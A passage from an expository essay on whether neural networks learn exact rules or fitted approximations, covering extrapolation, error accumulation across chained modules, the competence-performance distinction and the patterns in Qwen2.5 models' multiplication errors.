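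The criterion allows rounding, so a computer that squares a number passes. It also allows continuous outputs, such as an exactly calculated probability. A fitted network fails even if a threshold turns its output into a yes or no.

Universal correctness concerns only whether the answers are right, whereas this criterion also concerns why they are right. On a finite domain, requiring a network to preserve relations adds little, because a network that gets every sum modulo 113 right already preserves addition in its answers. The criterion is stricter because it requires the relations to be preserved "by construction". The ideal clock algorithm meets this requirement because adding residues corresponds exactly to adding angles. A trained clock network only approximates those angles, yet by the margin argument it can still answer every pair correctly. It is then universally correct but still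 a fitted approximation under Rocha and colleagues' definition.

Their best evidence is that ReLU networks can extrapolate |x| but not x², because only |x| consists of straight pieces. A network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner at zero matches it almost perfectly far outside that interval.

The criterion also makes a prediction about chains of modules. Suppose that stage k adds an error of at most εₖ, and that the correct version of the stage magnifies any error it receives by a factor of at most Lₖ. After n stages, the error is at most

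ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ.

Exact stages add no error, however many there are. If every stage adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the bound on the total error after 20 stages is about 105. But if every stage adds the same 0.0001 and halves the error it receives, the total stays below 0.0002, so approximate stages are good enough.

Approximation can also be enough outside the training data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a target that levels off, which a network whose output also levels off can stay close to far from the data without having learned anything about that region. A network therefore doesn't need structural equivalence to give answers within a tolerance, and the criterion is plausible only if "generalizes" means exact agreement.

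When answers are discrete, a system may give exactly the right ones even if it relies on a fitted component. The recursive adder of Cai and colleagues is provably correct, although a fitted network chooses every step. Rocha and colleagues say that a fully differentiable system would refute their claim if it used a fitted approximation and still matched a process that isn't piecewise linear, on inputs chosen to make the system fail. The recursive adder may not meet that test, since it calls discrete subprograms and people supplied the recursion. But it does show that a system can use a fitted component without adding error to the final answer.

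Rocha and colleagues don't present the criterion as a theorem, and they accept that approximation works for some tasks. They cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a transformation from a few examples. Models that wrote a program did better on precise calculation and on combining concepts, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on fuzzier perceptual puzzles.

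### Slips and wrong rules

People who know how to add still make mistakes, so a few errors may not show that a network lacks the rule. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on grammar.

A system can succeed at a task without the competence being tested, or fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The paper objects that researchers use this distinction almost only to discount language models' successes, and rarely to excuse their failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that in comparisons between people and models, the people may get instructions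 and practice trials that the models don't.

A network that gives even one wrong answer is not correct on every input, whatever caused the error. It might still compute its answers using the rule and sometimes make mistakes in carrying it out. But anyone who excuses an error as this kind of slip needs evidence, because otherwise no error could ever count against the claim that the network uses the rule.

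*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes judging a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and treating its answers to prompts as performance. This could help when a model fails to follow the required format despite giving the right sum a high probability, but not when it gives a wrong sum the highest probability.

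The pattern of errors is more informative than their number, because if a network has learned a wrong rule, we can use that rule to predict which inputs will fail and often what the wrong answers will be. For example, two adders for ten-digit numbers could each make about 31 or 32 errors in 10,000 random sums for different reasons. The first loses every carry that has to cross three or more columns whose digits sum to 9. The second follows the school method but makes random errors on 0.315% of sums. On 1,000 sums that all contain such a carry, the first gets every one wrong and the second about three.

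A tester can check whether a person's wrong answer was a slip by asking the same question again. This doesn't work on a network that runs without randomness, because it will repeat its mistake whether or not it has learned the right rule. The tester instead has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, or use different digits that produce the same carries.

Sato looked for such patterns in the Qwen2.5 models' multiplication errors. If a model recalls products from its training text, it should do better on common ones. The rank correlation between how often a product appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model answers correctly fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato takes this as further evidence that the larger models calculate. But the largest model made so few errors that its correlation could not have exceeded about 0.21,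 whereas the smallest model's could have reached 0.86. As a share of the possible maximum, the correlation fell only from about 31% to 18%.

Sato also found that carries reduced the odds of a correct answer more in larger models. This suggests that the models are calculating, since carries should not make products harder for a model that only recalls them. But a model with a faulty rule for carrying would show the same pattern as one that sometimes misapplies the correct rule. To tell them apart, a tester would have to infer a faulty rule from some of the errors and check whether it predicts the wrong answers to new products.
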